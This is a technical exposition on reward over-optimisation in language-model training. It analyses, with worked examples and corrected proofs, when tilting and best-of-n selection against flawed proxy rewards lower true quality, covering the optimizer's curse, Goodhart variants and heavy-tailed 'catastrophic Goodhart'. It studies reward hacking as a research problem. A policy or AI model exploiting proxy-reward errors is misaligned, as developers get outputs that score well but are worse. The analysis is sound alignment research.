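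The condition also applies to best-of-$n$. When no scores tie, the best-of-$n$ distribution $n F(y)^{n-1} \pi_0(y)$ is the base policy tilted by the score $\ln F(y)$ with strength $n - 1$, where $F(y)$ is the share of base responses that score no higher than $y$. If we treat $n$ as continuous, the expected true reward therefore changes with $n$ at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(r, \ln F)$, where the covariance is taken under the best-of-$n$ distribution. Khalaf and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for the best choice of $n$.

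Best-of-$n$ nearly matches tilting on the proxy reward, but its true reward can be very different. In the three-response example, where we can calculate the probabilities directly despite the ties, the true reward under best-of-$n$ peaks at 0.91 when $n = 38$. The exploit is then at most 38 times as likely as under the base policy and makes up 3.7% of the selected responses. The tilted policy with the same KL divergence, 2.19 nats, gives the exploit 24% of the time and has a true reward of 0.37. Its proxy reward is higher, 1.10 against 1.02, because tilting maximises the proxy reward for a given KL divergence, not the true reward.

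### From a rate of change to a total gain

Adding up the rates of change from 0 to $t$ gives the total change in true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Apple, derive the same total in a single step, using only the base policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(r,\; \frac{e^{t \hat r}}{Z}\right).$$

In the identity, the fraction is the factor by which tilting multiplies a response's probability. Averaging $r$ times this factor under the base policy therefore gives the average of $r$ under the tilted policy. The factor averages 1 under the base policy, so the difference between the tilted and base averages of $r$ is the covariance of $r$ and the factor under the base policy. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) contains the same identity.

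This covariance under the base policy can be negative even when $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(r, \hat r)$ is positive, because it uses the exponential of the proxy reward rather than the proxy reward itself. At $t = 3$ in the example, the factors are 0.30 for the ordinary response, 6.1 for the good one and 123 for the exploit. The covariance is $0.099 \times 6.1 - 0.001 \times 123 - 0.098 = 0.38$, which equals the rise in expected true reward from 0.10 to 0.48. At $t = 5$ the exploit's factor is 586 and the covariance is −0.29.

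When success is measured by the proxy itself, the total gain is $\beta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the tilted and base policies, as the previous section showed. This sum is called the Jeffreys divergence. At $t = 3$, where $\beta = 1/3$, the two divergences are 1.36 and 0.89 nats, so the proxy reward rises by 0.75, from 0.10 to 0.85.

The covariance form lets developers predict the effect of tilting without any training. They draw responses from the base policy, score them, and reweight them by $e^{t \hat r}$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about a thousand responses per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain in the reward being maximised, although small values of $\beta$ needed more. Predicting the true reward also requires a stand-in for it, such as a gold reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses this approach with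 a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt and computes the tilted policies' gold reward and KL divergence exactly on each pool.

Such a prediction cannot include responses that the sample missed. In the three-response example, a sample of 1,000 contains no exploit 37% of the time, and in those cases the predicted true reward rises smoothly towards 1. The sample size also limits the KL divergence, because a reweighting of $n$ sampled responses can be at most $\ln n$ nats from equal weights. For a sample of 10,000, this limit is 9.21 nats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' curve for their safety task, estimated from 10,000 responses per prompt, ends at 9.14 nats. It probably ends there because of the sample size, though the policies themselves could move further.

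#### Does the gain follow a square-root law?

Earlier researchers had observed that the reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their exact formula disproves this scaling. It disproves it only as a universal law. Suppose that the proxy reward under the base policy follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Tilting gives another normal distribution, with mean $\mu + t\sigma^2$ and the same variance. Each of the two KL divergences is then $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and the gain is

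$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r] = t\sigma^2 = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_0)}.$$

The square-root law is exact here, and the Jeffreys formula gives the same answer, since $\beta \times t^2\sigma^2 = t\sigma^2$.

For other distributions, the law holds approximately at the start. The KL divergence grows at the rate $t\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$, so for small $t$ it is about $t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)/2$, while the gain is about $t\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$. The law fails later if the variance changes. In the three-response example, the variance grows fourfold by $t = 3$, and the proxy reward rises by 0.75, whereas the law would predict 0.50 from the initial variance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Mroueh and Nitsure that a square-root formula is an upper bound when extreme rewards are at least as rare as under some normal distribution.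 The exact formula is consistent with this bound.

#### Can the loss grow exponentially?

Write $\pi^*$ for the policy tilted by the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' expression for the loss from using the proxy instead is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(r,\; \frac{e^{t r}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{t r}]}\left(1 - \frac{e^{t\, e(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e^{t\, e(y)}]}\right)\right).$$

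The three-response example lets us compare their claim of exponential growth with the actual loss.

| t | True reward, tilted by r | True reward, tilted by r̂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.230 | 0.222 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.448 | 0.401 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.481 | 0.207 |
| 4 | 0.857 | 0.261 | 0.596 |
| 5 | 0.942 | −0.195 | 1.137 |
| 8 | 0.997 | −0.936 | 1.933 |

The loss grows more than sixfold from $t = 1$ to $t = 2$, but slightly less than twofold from $t = 4$ to $t = 5$. It levels off towards 2, the full range of the true reward. Exponential growth describes at most the early stage, when overrated responses are still rare. A loss can also occur without over-optimisation, as at $t = 2$, where the true reward is still rising.

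Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most the product of the standard deviation of the true reward, the root-mean-square error of the proxy, and $W/\beta$, where $W$ is the largest factor by which tilting can multiply a response's probability. The standard deviation and the error are both measured under the base policy. For bounded rewards, $W$ may grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, but it cannot exceed one divided by the probability of the rarest response. In the example, $W$ cannot exceed 1,000, and at $t = 5$ the limit on the loss is 143. This limit is far too loose to be reassuring, but it shows why a small average error on the base policy's responses, 0.095 here, is compatible with a large loss.

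#### An error that comparisons cannot reveal

An appendix to the same paper describes one way such errors could arise. Suppose labelers compare web-search answers only with each other, and answers from memory only with each other. Adding a constant to the scores of all the web-search answers then changes no comparison in the data, so a reward model can fit the labels perfectly and still overrate the whole group.

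The covariance condition tells us when this matters. Let a share $p$ of the current responses come from the overrated group, and let that group be worse on average by $d$ and overrated relative to the other by $D$. Apart from this offset the scores are correct. The covariance of true reward and error is then $-p(1-p)\,dD$. The variance of the true reward is $V + p(1-p)\,d^2$, where $V$ is the average variance within the groups. The true reward falls when

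$$D > d + \frac{V}{p(1-p)\,d}.$$

With an even split, $d = 1$ and $V = 0.25$, the offset has to exceed 2. It must be larger if one group is rare or if quality varies a lot within the groups, because optimisation then gains more from picking the better answers inside each group. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend asking labelers how strongly they prefer an answer. Comparing some answers across the two groups would also help, since one could then estimate the offset with the Bradley-Terry formula.

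### How many times can the true reward turn?

In the three-response example, the true reward rises to a single peak and then falls. If over-optimisation could only take this form, developers could increase $t$ or $n$ until the true reward first declined, and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that almost no other form is possible.

They consider methods with one parameter $\theta$, such as $n$ in best-of-$n$, in which increasing $\theta$ raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence. Their *hacking threshold* is a value $\theta^\dagger$ at which the true reward is higher than at every larger $\theta$. They choose the largest such value, but this must be a mistake. If the true reward keeps falling after its peak, every later value also meets this condition, so there is no largest one. The smallest such value is the peak, where the true reward starts to fall.

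Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows four shapes for the true reward as $\theta$ increases:

- It rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking and which corresponds to over-optimisation after an initial gain.
- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- It falls throughout.

In each case the curve has at most one turning point. This holds when raising $\theta$ always shifts probability towards higher proxy scores in a regular way, as tilting and best-of-$n$ do, and the true reward is bounded and non-negative. The true reward can otherwise vary in any way along the proxy scale.

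#### A counterexample

Such a condition is necessary. We can add a fourth response to the earlier three, with a base probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 1, and reduce the probability of the ordinary response to match. As $t$ grows, the true reward now has two turning points, rising to 0.49 near $t = 2.85$ and falling to −0.23 near $t = 5.75$ before climbing towards 1. Adding 1 to every true reward makes them all non-negative without moving the turning points, so the example meets the theorem's conditions. Best-of-$n$ behaves the same way on these four responses. The true reward peaks at 0.91 near $n = 38$, drops to about −0.98 when $n$ is in the thousands, and becomes positive again at about $n = 693{,}000$.

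The proof goes wrong in its last step. Khalaf and colleagues write the rate of change of the true reward as the average of a product, $r(y)\,\psi(y,\theta)$, where $\psi$ is the rate at which a response's log-probability changes with $\theta$. For tilting, $\psi$ is the response's proxy score minus the current average. At any given $\theta$, the product changes sign only once as the proxy score increases. They then apply Karlin's theorem that averaging a function over such a family of distributions cannot create additional sign changes as $\theta$ varies. But the theorem requires the function to stay fixed, and here the product changes with $\theta$ because $\psi$ does. Although the product changes sign only once at each $\theta$, nothing prevents its average from changing sign repeatedly as $\theta$ varies.

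#### The condition that the theorem needs

The missing condition concerns the average true reward at each proxy score. Tilting multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same score by the same factor, so the average true reward at each score stays the same, as *Steered Not Stirred* also proves. Only the frequency of each score changes. How the policy's overall true reward changes with further tilting therefore depends on how common each score is under the base policy and on the average true reward at that score.

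Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the corrected result for best-of-$n$. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at quantile $u$ of the proxy score, so that $Q(0.99)$ describes responses that outscore 99% of the others. An extra sample makes a difference only if it beats the best of the first $n$. The probability that the previous best lies below $u$ and the new sample above it is $u^n(1-u)$. Let $V_n$ be the expected true reward of best-of-$n$. Adding up the changes in $Q$ that the new sample jumps over gives

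$$V_{n+1} - V_n = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

Here the function being averaged, the change in $Q$, stays the same as $n$ grows, so the argument about sign changes is valid. The best-of-$n$ curve therefore has no more turning points than $Q$. If $Q$ has a single peak, the curve has at most one, and if $Q$ never falls, the curve never falls either.

A similar argument works for tilting. For any level $c$, the average true reward at each proxy score, minus $c$, does not depend on $t$, so Karlin's theorem applies to it. If the average true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, it exceeds $c$ on at most one interval of proxy scores, so the policy's true reward exceeds $c$ on at most one interval of $t$. Since this holds for every $c$, the policy's true reward cannot fall and then rise again as $t$ increases. The four-response example does not meet this condition, because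 its average true reward goes from 0 to 1, down to −1 and back up to 1.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues constructed the true reward to meet this condition. They drew 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy, except among the top-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the proxy rose. Real reward models are not guaranteed to meet the condition. Under tilting, it is also harder to satisfy for many prompts at once, because the average of several single-peaked curves can have several peaks if the curves peak at different values of $t$.

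Which of the four shapes occurs depends on the true reward across the whole proxy scale. Khalaf and colleagues derive the shape from the slope of the true reward at the very bottom and very top of the scale. The slope at the top determines what happens at large $n$, but the slope at the bottom does not determine the effect of the second sample, because best-of-1 draws from the whole base policy. Suppose average quality rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of proxy scores and then falls steadily to 0 at the top. By their rule the true reward should first rise, but it drops from 0.50 for a single sample to 0.37 for best-of-2 and keeps falling.

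Gui and colleagues looked for declines in public data covering 13 reward models, five tasks whose answers software can check, and 32 responses per prompt from each of four base models. The true reward here is the share of correct answers. Only one of the 65 combinations of task and reward model showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. With Eurus-RM-7B on a set of programming problems, correctness peaked at $n = 2$ and then dropped 5.9 percentage points by $n = 32$. Three other reward models lowered correctness on these problems from the second sample onwards, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

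These data cover only weak optimisation, because best-of-32 is at most 2.5 nats from the base policy. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of proxy scores has little effect until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$. The exploit in the three-response example is in the top thousandth of proxy scores, so best-of-32 would select it only about 3% of the time.

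## Random errors in the reward and the selection of overrated outputs

In the examples so far, the harmful reward errors favoured bad responses. Errors that favour neither good nor bad responses also matter. Suppose a reward model overrates as many responses as it underrates, by similar amounts, at every level of quality. Its errors average zero over all responses, but overrated responses are over-represented among the ones it scores highest, because being overrated helps a response get a high score.

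Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each worth exactly 0. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1 and picks the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average. That average would be 1.03 with four options and 1.77 with sixteen, so the expected shortfall grows with the number of options even though the individual estimates are no less accurate.

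The effect is also called the *winner's curse*, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same problem in systems that fit a model to data and then optimise against it. Even a very accurate model can have errors that the optimisation exploits.

"Random" here describes how the errors are distributed across responses. A typical reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so neither scoring it again nor training longer averages out the error.

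### How much of a high score is real

Suppose that under the base policy the true reward $r$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$, and that the error $e$ is normal with mean zero and independent of $r$. The covariance of $r$ with the proxy $\hat r = r + e$ is then $\mathrm{Var}(r)$, and the variance of the proxy is $\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(e)$. Let

$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

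The quantity $r - k\hat r$ has zero covariance with $\hat r$. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance implies independence, so the average of $r - k\hat r$ is the same at every proxy score, namely $\mu - k\mu$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \hat r = x] = \mu + k\,(x - \mu).$$

When the true reward and the error have equal variances, $k = \tfrac12$, and a response that scores 3 points above average is on average 1.5 points better than average and 1.5 points overrated. The ratio $k$ is also the square of the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, so even with a correlation of 0.9, error accounts on average for 19% of the amount by which a high-scoring response exceeds the average score.

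Gao and colleagues give a slightly more general version:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \hat r = x] = \mathbb{E}[r] + \big(x - \mathbb{E}[r] - \mathbb{E}[e]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(e)} + \varepsilon.$$

The true reward must be normal and the error independent of it, but the error may have a non-zero mean. If the error is also normal, $\varepsilon = 0$. If it has another distribution but stays within some distance $\delta$ of its mean, $\varepsilon$ becomes negligible compared with $\mathrm{Var}(e)$ as $\delta$ shrinks. This second case covers small errors at a fixed score, not extreme scores. Such an error can inflate a score by at most $\delta$ more than its mean, but the formula's estimate of the error keeps growing with $x$, so the formula overestimates the error at very high scores.

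Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the same ratio on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the version with the highest score on a small set of test questions won. The scores were noisy because the set was small. Hu and Tang also scored every version on 600 held-out questions and used some of these to simulate selection on smaller sets. With 16 questions, the winner's real lead over the average of its round was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 questions, the normal formula predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. It overestimated the fraction when the effects of rewrites were far from normally distributed, for example when a few rewrites were disastrous.

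In a separate check with 16 questions, the winners' measured leads overstated their real leads by 5.0 percentage points on average. Shrinking the measured leads by an estimated ratio reduced the discrepancy to 0.6 points or less. This suggests the formula can be useful even when the distributions are not exactly normal. Hu and Tang could reduce the noise by adding questions, but developers cannot reduce the errors of a finished reward model this way.

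Shrinking the scores corrects the estimates but does not necessarily change their order. If all responses have the same error variance, shrinking multiplies every score by the same factor $k$, which leaves the order unchanged and has the same effect on the policy as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. The order can change only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1. A response with a score of 3 and an error variance of 3 has an expected true reward of 0.75, while one with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true reward of 1.6. The standard objective uses the raw scores, so it favors the first response even though its expected true reward is lower.

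### The square-root law and its ceiling

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. For a normal proxy, the square-root law from the previous section is exact. Tilting raises the mean by $ts^2 = s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ and leaves the variance unchanged.

Tilting changes how common each score is but not the average true reward at that score. The true reward therefore gains the fraction $k$ of what the proxy gains:

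$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = k\,s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_0)}.$$

If the true reward and the error both have variance 1, then $s = \sqrt2$, and at a divergence of 2 nats the proxy rises by 2.83 while the true reward rises by 1.41. Optimizing a reward without errors would have raised the true reward by 2 at the same divergence. Half of the proxy's gain is therefore error, but the errors reduce the true gain by only 29%. In general, the true gain equals the gain from an error-free reward times the correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

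Best-of-$n$ follows a similar law. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that for normal rewards the best of $n$ responses is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, and that the average approaches this bound as $n$ grows. At $n = 16$ the bound is 2.35 standard deviations and the actual average is 1.77. With the variances above, the proxy gains 2.50 and the true reward gains 1.25, slightly less than the 2.71 and 1.35 that tilting would give at the same KL divergence of 1.84 nats.

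For other distributions, the square root can still serve as a ceiling. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this for rewards that are *sub-Gaussian* under the base policy (later papers credit the result to Mroueh and Nitsure). A reward with base average $\mu$ is sub-Gaussian if, for some constant $\sigma$ and every $t$,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(\hat r - \mu)}\big] \le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

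For a normal reward this is an equality with $\sigma = s$. In other cases $\sigma$ may have to be larger than the standard deviation.

The ceiling follows from the training objective, whose maximum is $\beta \ln Z$. No policy can exceed that maximum, so $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \beta \ln Z$ for every policy $\pi$. Mroueh starts from the same inequality, under the name of the Donsker-Varadhan formula. Subtracting $\mu$ from both sides, writing $\beta = 1/t$ and applying the sub-Gaussian condition gives

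$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The inequality holds for every positive $t$. Its right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Since $\pi$ can be any policy, this bound holds for every training algorithm.

Any score that lies between two fixed values is sub-Gaussian, with $\sigma$ at most half the distance between them. In the earlier example, the reward is 1 for programs that pass their tests and 0 for the rest, and a quarter of the base policy's programs pass. Conditioning the base policy on passing raises the mean reward by 0.75 at a KL divergence of 1.39 nats, where the ceiling on the gain is 0.83. Learned reward models usually don't bound their scores, so Mroueh also covers somewhat heavier tails, for which the ceiling has an additional term proportional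 to the KL divergence.

The same argument applies to the true reward. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian with constant $\sigma_r$, its average cannot rise or fall by more than $\sigma_r\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Limiting the KL divergence therefore limits the possible damage, even if nothing is known about the reward errors. This bound is loose, however. With $\sigma_r = 1$, a divergence of 2 nats allows anything from a loss of 2 to a gain of 2.

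### Why random errors alone do not lower the true reward

When the error is independent of the true reward, the weight $e^{t\hat r}$ separates into $e^{tr}$ and $e^{te}$, each of which acts on its own quantity. The two therefore remain independent under the tilted policy at every $t$. Their covariance stays at zero, and the covariance condition gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r] = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(r) \ge 0.$$

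This proof requires only that $Z$ be finite, so the distributions need not be normal, but errors with heavy tails can make $Z$ infinite. At a given $\beta$, the expected true reward is exactly what a perfect reward would have achieved, and the errors only move the policy further from the base policy. In the example with equal variances, one of the 2 nats comes from raising the true reward and the other from raising the error.

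The correlation between proxy and true reward can weaken among the top-scoring responses even without over-optimisation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that, with independent normal errors, this correlation falls slowly to zero as the selection becomes stricter. When the true reward and the error have equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 over all responses but only 0.30 among the top 1%. These top responses have similar proxy rewards, so differences in proxy reward explain little of the variation in their true rewards. But each additional point of proxy reward still brings half a point of true reward on average.

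Even when errors are independent of the true reward, drawing more samples in best-of-$n$ can lower the expected true reward. With normal errors, more samples always help, because average quality rises steadily with the score. But suppose the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact except that it overrates a random 1% of responses by 10 points. Once the sample contains an overrated response, best-of-$n$ nearly always selects it, whatever its quality. The expected true reward climbs to 1.54 at $n = 25$ and falls to 0.82 near $n = 230$. It then rises again, because larger samples contain several overrated responses and best-of-$n$ selects the best of them. Under tilting, the same errors never lower the true reward.

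Random errors can also do harm when the alternative to the selected candidate is better than the average candidate. Hu and Tang consider a loop that replaces its current instruction whenever a rewrite scores higher. If all rewrites are equally bad and worse than the current instruction, any rewrite that scores higher does so by luck. With fresh test questions in every round, the loop records a gain at each replacement while the real accuracy of its instructions drifts downwards. In their experiments, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements, so the danger is plausible. However, a decline they saw in exploratory runs did not recur in their pre-registered runs, which used the same questions in every round.

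### A proxy that stops tracking quality at high scores

A large gap between predicted and actual outcomes can arise without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noiseless example in which the best treatment is an intermediate one and the most extreme treatment has an outcome of zero. Optimising a model that meets the usual standards of accuracy nevertheless selects the extreme treatment. If the best treatment is in the upper half of the range, the model predicts that the extreme treatment will achieve at least three quarters of the best possible outcome. The model's error is systematic, and optimisation moves towards the region where the error is largest.

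We can build a similar flaw into the reward by letting the average true reward at proxy score $x$ follow a curve instead of a straight line:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \hat r = x] = c_1 x - c_2 x^2,$$

with $c_1$ and $c_2$ positive. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which is true up to a point. Let the proxy be normal under the base policy with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Tilting moves its mean to $m = ts^2$ and leaves the variance at $s^2$, so the average of $x^2$ rises from $s^2$ to $m^2 + s^2$. The true reward gains $c_1 m - c_2 m^2$. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square-root law gives $m = s\sqrt2\,d$, and the gain becomes

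$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = c_1 s\sqrt2\,d - 2c_2 s^2 d^2.$$

The first term dominates near the base policy, but the second overtakes it as the policy moves further away. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to their best-of-$n$ measurements.

The table compares this flaw with purely random errors. The proxy has $s = 1$ in both cases. The random errors have $k = \tfrac12$, and the curve has $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.25$.

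| t | β | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain, random errors | True gain, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |

With the curve, the gain in true reward reaches its maximum of 1 at 2 nats and returns to zero at 8 nats. The wrong proxy would look better in a test on the base policy's responses, where the proxy with random errors has a correlation of 0.71 with the true reward, while the proxy with the curve has a correlation of 0.94 if every response lies exactly on the curve. Average quality starts to fall only above a score of 2, which about 2.3% of base responses exceed. At 8 nats, the average score is 4, which about three in 100,000 base responses exceed.

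In general, the peak gain is $c_1^2/(4c_2)$, and the policy reaches it at a KL divergence of $c_1^2/(8c_2^2s^2)$. The gain falls back to zero at four times that divergence. Halving $c_2$ doubles the peak gain and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs, so even a modest improvement in the reward model at high scores allows much more optimisation. Adding independent normal errors to the proxy does not change the peak gain, but the policy has to move further from the base policy to reach it.

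Best-of-$n$ does somewhat better than the tilted policy on the same curve, because its selected scores vary less and fewer of them fall far beyond the peak. Its gain reaches a maximum of about 1.2 near $n = 35$ and disappears only when $n$ is in the tens of thousands.

The quadratic cannot describe real quality at every score, because it predicts an unlimited loss, and a true reward with a lowest possible value must level off. The predicted loss also grows in proportion to the KL divergence, which is faster than the square-root bound allows for a sub-Gaussian true reward. This does not contradict the bound, because the quadratic makes very bad outcomes more probable than the sub-Gaussian condition permits.

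Mroueh derives an upper bound on the true reward that is also a square root minus a term proportional to a KL divergence. The proof assumes that the proxy's overestimation grows at least in proportion to that divergence. Independent normal errors do not satisfy this assumption when $t$ is large, so the bound turns down only if we assume a systematic error.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail. Random errors produce the *regressional* effect, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. The quadratic curve is an example of the *extremal* effect, in which optimisation reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. They call this particular case model insufficiency, where a simple model omits terms that are small in the observed range but large outside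 it. *Causal* effects occur when changing the proxy does not change the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. *Adversarial* effects require an agent that exploits the proxy for its own goals, and Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak for that. They attribute the decline of the gold reward in their experiments mainly to the extremal effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the regressional effect easier to correct, using Bayes' rule. For the rewards here, a sample of base responses with reliable quality labels is enough to estimate $k$, but it contains almost no responses with scores near 4, so it cannot confirm that the fitted curve still holds there.

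## Rare, extreme errors at the top of the reward scale

Tilting gives responses exponentially more weight as their scores rise, so a few extreme errors at the top of the scale can matter more than the average error size.

Suppose the true reward is normally distributed under the base policy, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One reward model makes independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. A second is exact except on one response of average quality, which it overrates by 20 points. The base policy gives that response once in a million samples, so the second model's root-mean-square error is only 0.02, a fiftieth of the first model's. At $\beta = 1$, the policy tilted by the first model gains one point of true reward, as much as it would with a perfect reward model. The policy tilted by the second model gives the overrated response 99.7% of the time and gains almost no true reward.

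### How a heavy tail makes exploits cheap

The strongest version of this problem comes from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Let $S(x)$ be the share of base responses with a score above $x$. The distribution of scores is *heavy-tailed* if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{\lambda x} S(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0,$$

which means that high scores become rare more slowly than under any exponential. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

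Their Theorem 1 states that if the base distribution is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some other distribution has a mean as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the base as close to zero as one likes. Take a distribution with $S(x) = 1/x^2$ for $x \ge 1$, whose mean is 2. Only one response in a million scores above 1,000, and those responses average 2,000. Raising their total probability to 0.005 raises the mean by about 10. The KL divergence is

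$$0.005 \ln\frac{0.005}{0.000001} + 0.995 \ln\frac{0.995}{0.999999} = 0.0426 - 0.0050 = 0.038 \text{ nats}.$$

Shifting a normally distributed reward upwards by 10 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of $10^2/2 = 50$ nats from the original policy. With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less divergence, and the amount falls further as the policy uses rarer and more extreme responses.

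| Scores made more likely | Probability, base policy | New probability | Rise in mean | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 9.9 | 0.26 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.005 | 10.0 | 0.038 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0005 | 10.0 | 0.0049 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.000005 | 10.0 | 0.00007 |

The general proof uses the same construction. We choose a high threshold $a$ and raise the total probability of scores above it to $c/a$, keeping the relative probabilities within each side of the threshold unchanged. The scores above the threshold are all at least $a$, so the mean rises by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is at most $(c/a)\ln(1/S(a))$. With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/S(a))$ is eventually smaller than $\lambda a$ for any $\lambda > 0$, so the divergence eventually falls below $c\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ can be arbitrarily small,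 the divergence approaches zero as $a$ grows. With an exponential tail, $S(a) = e^{-\lambda a}$ for a fixed $\lambda$, and the divergence approaches $c\lambda$ instead.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to policies that write text one token at a time. Their construction multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its score, so the KL divergence between the new policy and the original equals the KL divergence between their score distributions.

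A KL penalty cannot prevent this, because $Z$ is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward and the penalised objective has no maximum. In the example, a policy can raise the mean reward by 1,000 with a KL divergence of 0.0095 nats by producing outputs that score above a million with probability 0.0005. Even at $\beta = 100$, the penalty is less than one point. A fixed limit on the KL divergence also fails, because policies within any positive limit can have an arbitrarily high mean reward.

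Strictly speaking, a reward for texts of limited length cannot be heavy-tailed, because there are only finitely many such texts. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to large enough values. An optimal policy then exists, but it can change abruptly with $\beta$. If we cap the scores in the example at 1,000, the optimal policy produces a text with the top score 2% of the time at $\beta = 100$ and 89% of the time at $\beta = 50$.

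### What happens to the true reward

With a light tail, a small KL divergence does limit the gain in reward. The inequality behind the square-root ceiling in the previous section bounds the gain by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)/t + \frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{t(\hat r - \mu)}]$, where $\mu$ is the average reward under the base policy $\pi_0$. If the last term is finite for some positive $t$, the gain is bounded at every KL divergence and shrinks to zero as the divergence does. This is Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 2. For a heavy tail, the last term is infinite at every positive $t$, so the inequality gives no limit.

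Together, the two theorems imply that if the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the base policy, but their true reward is at most negligibly higher than the base policy's. This outcome is called *catastrophic Goodhart*. The name suggests more damage than the theorems establish. A policy that behaves like the base policy 99.5% of the time may be about as useful as the base policy, in which case the developers lose only the improvement they trained for.

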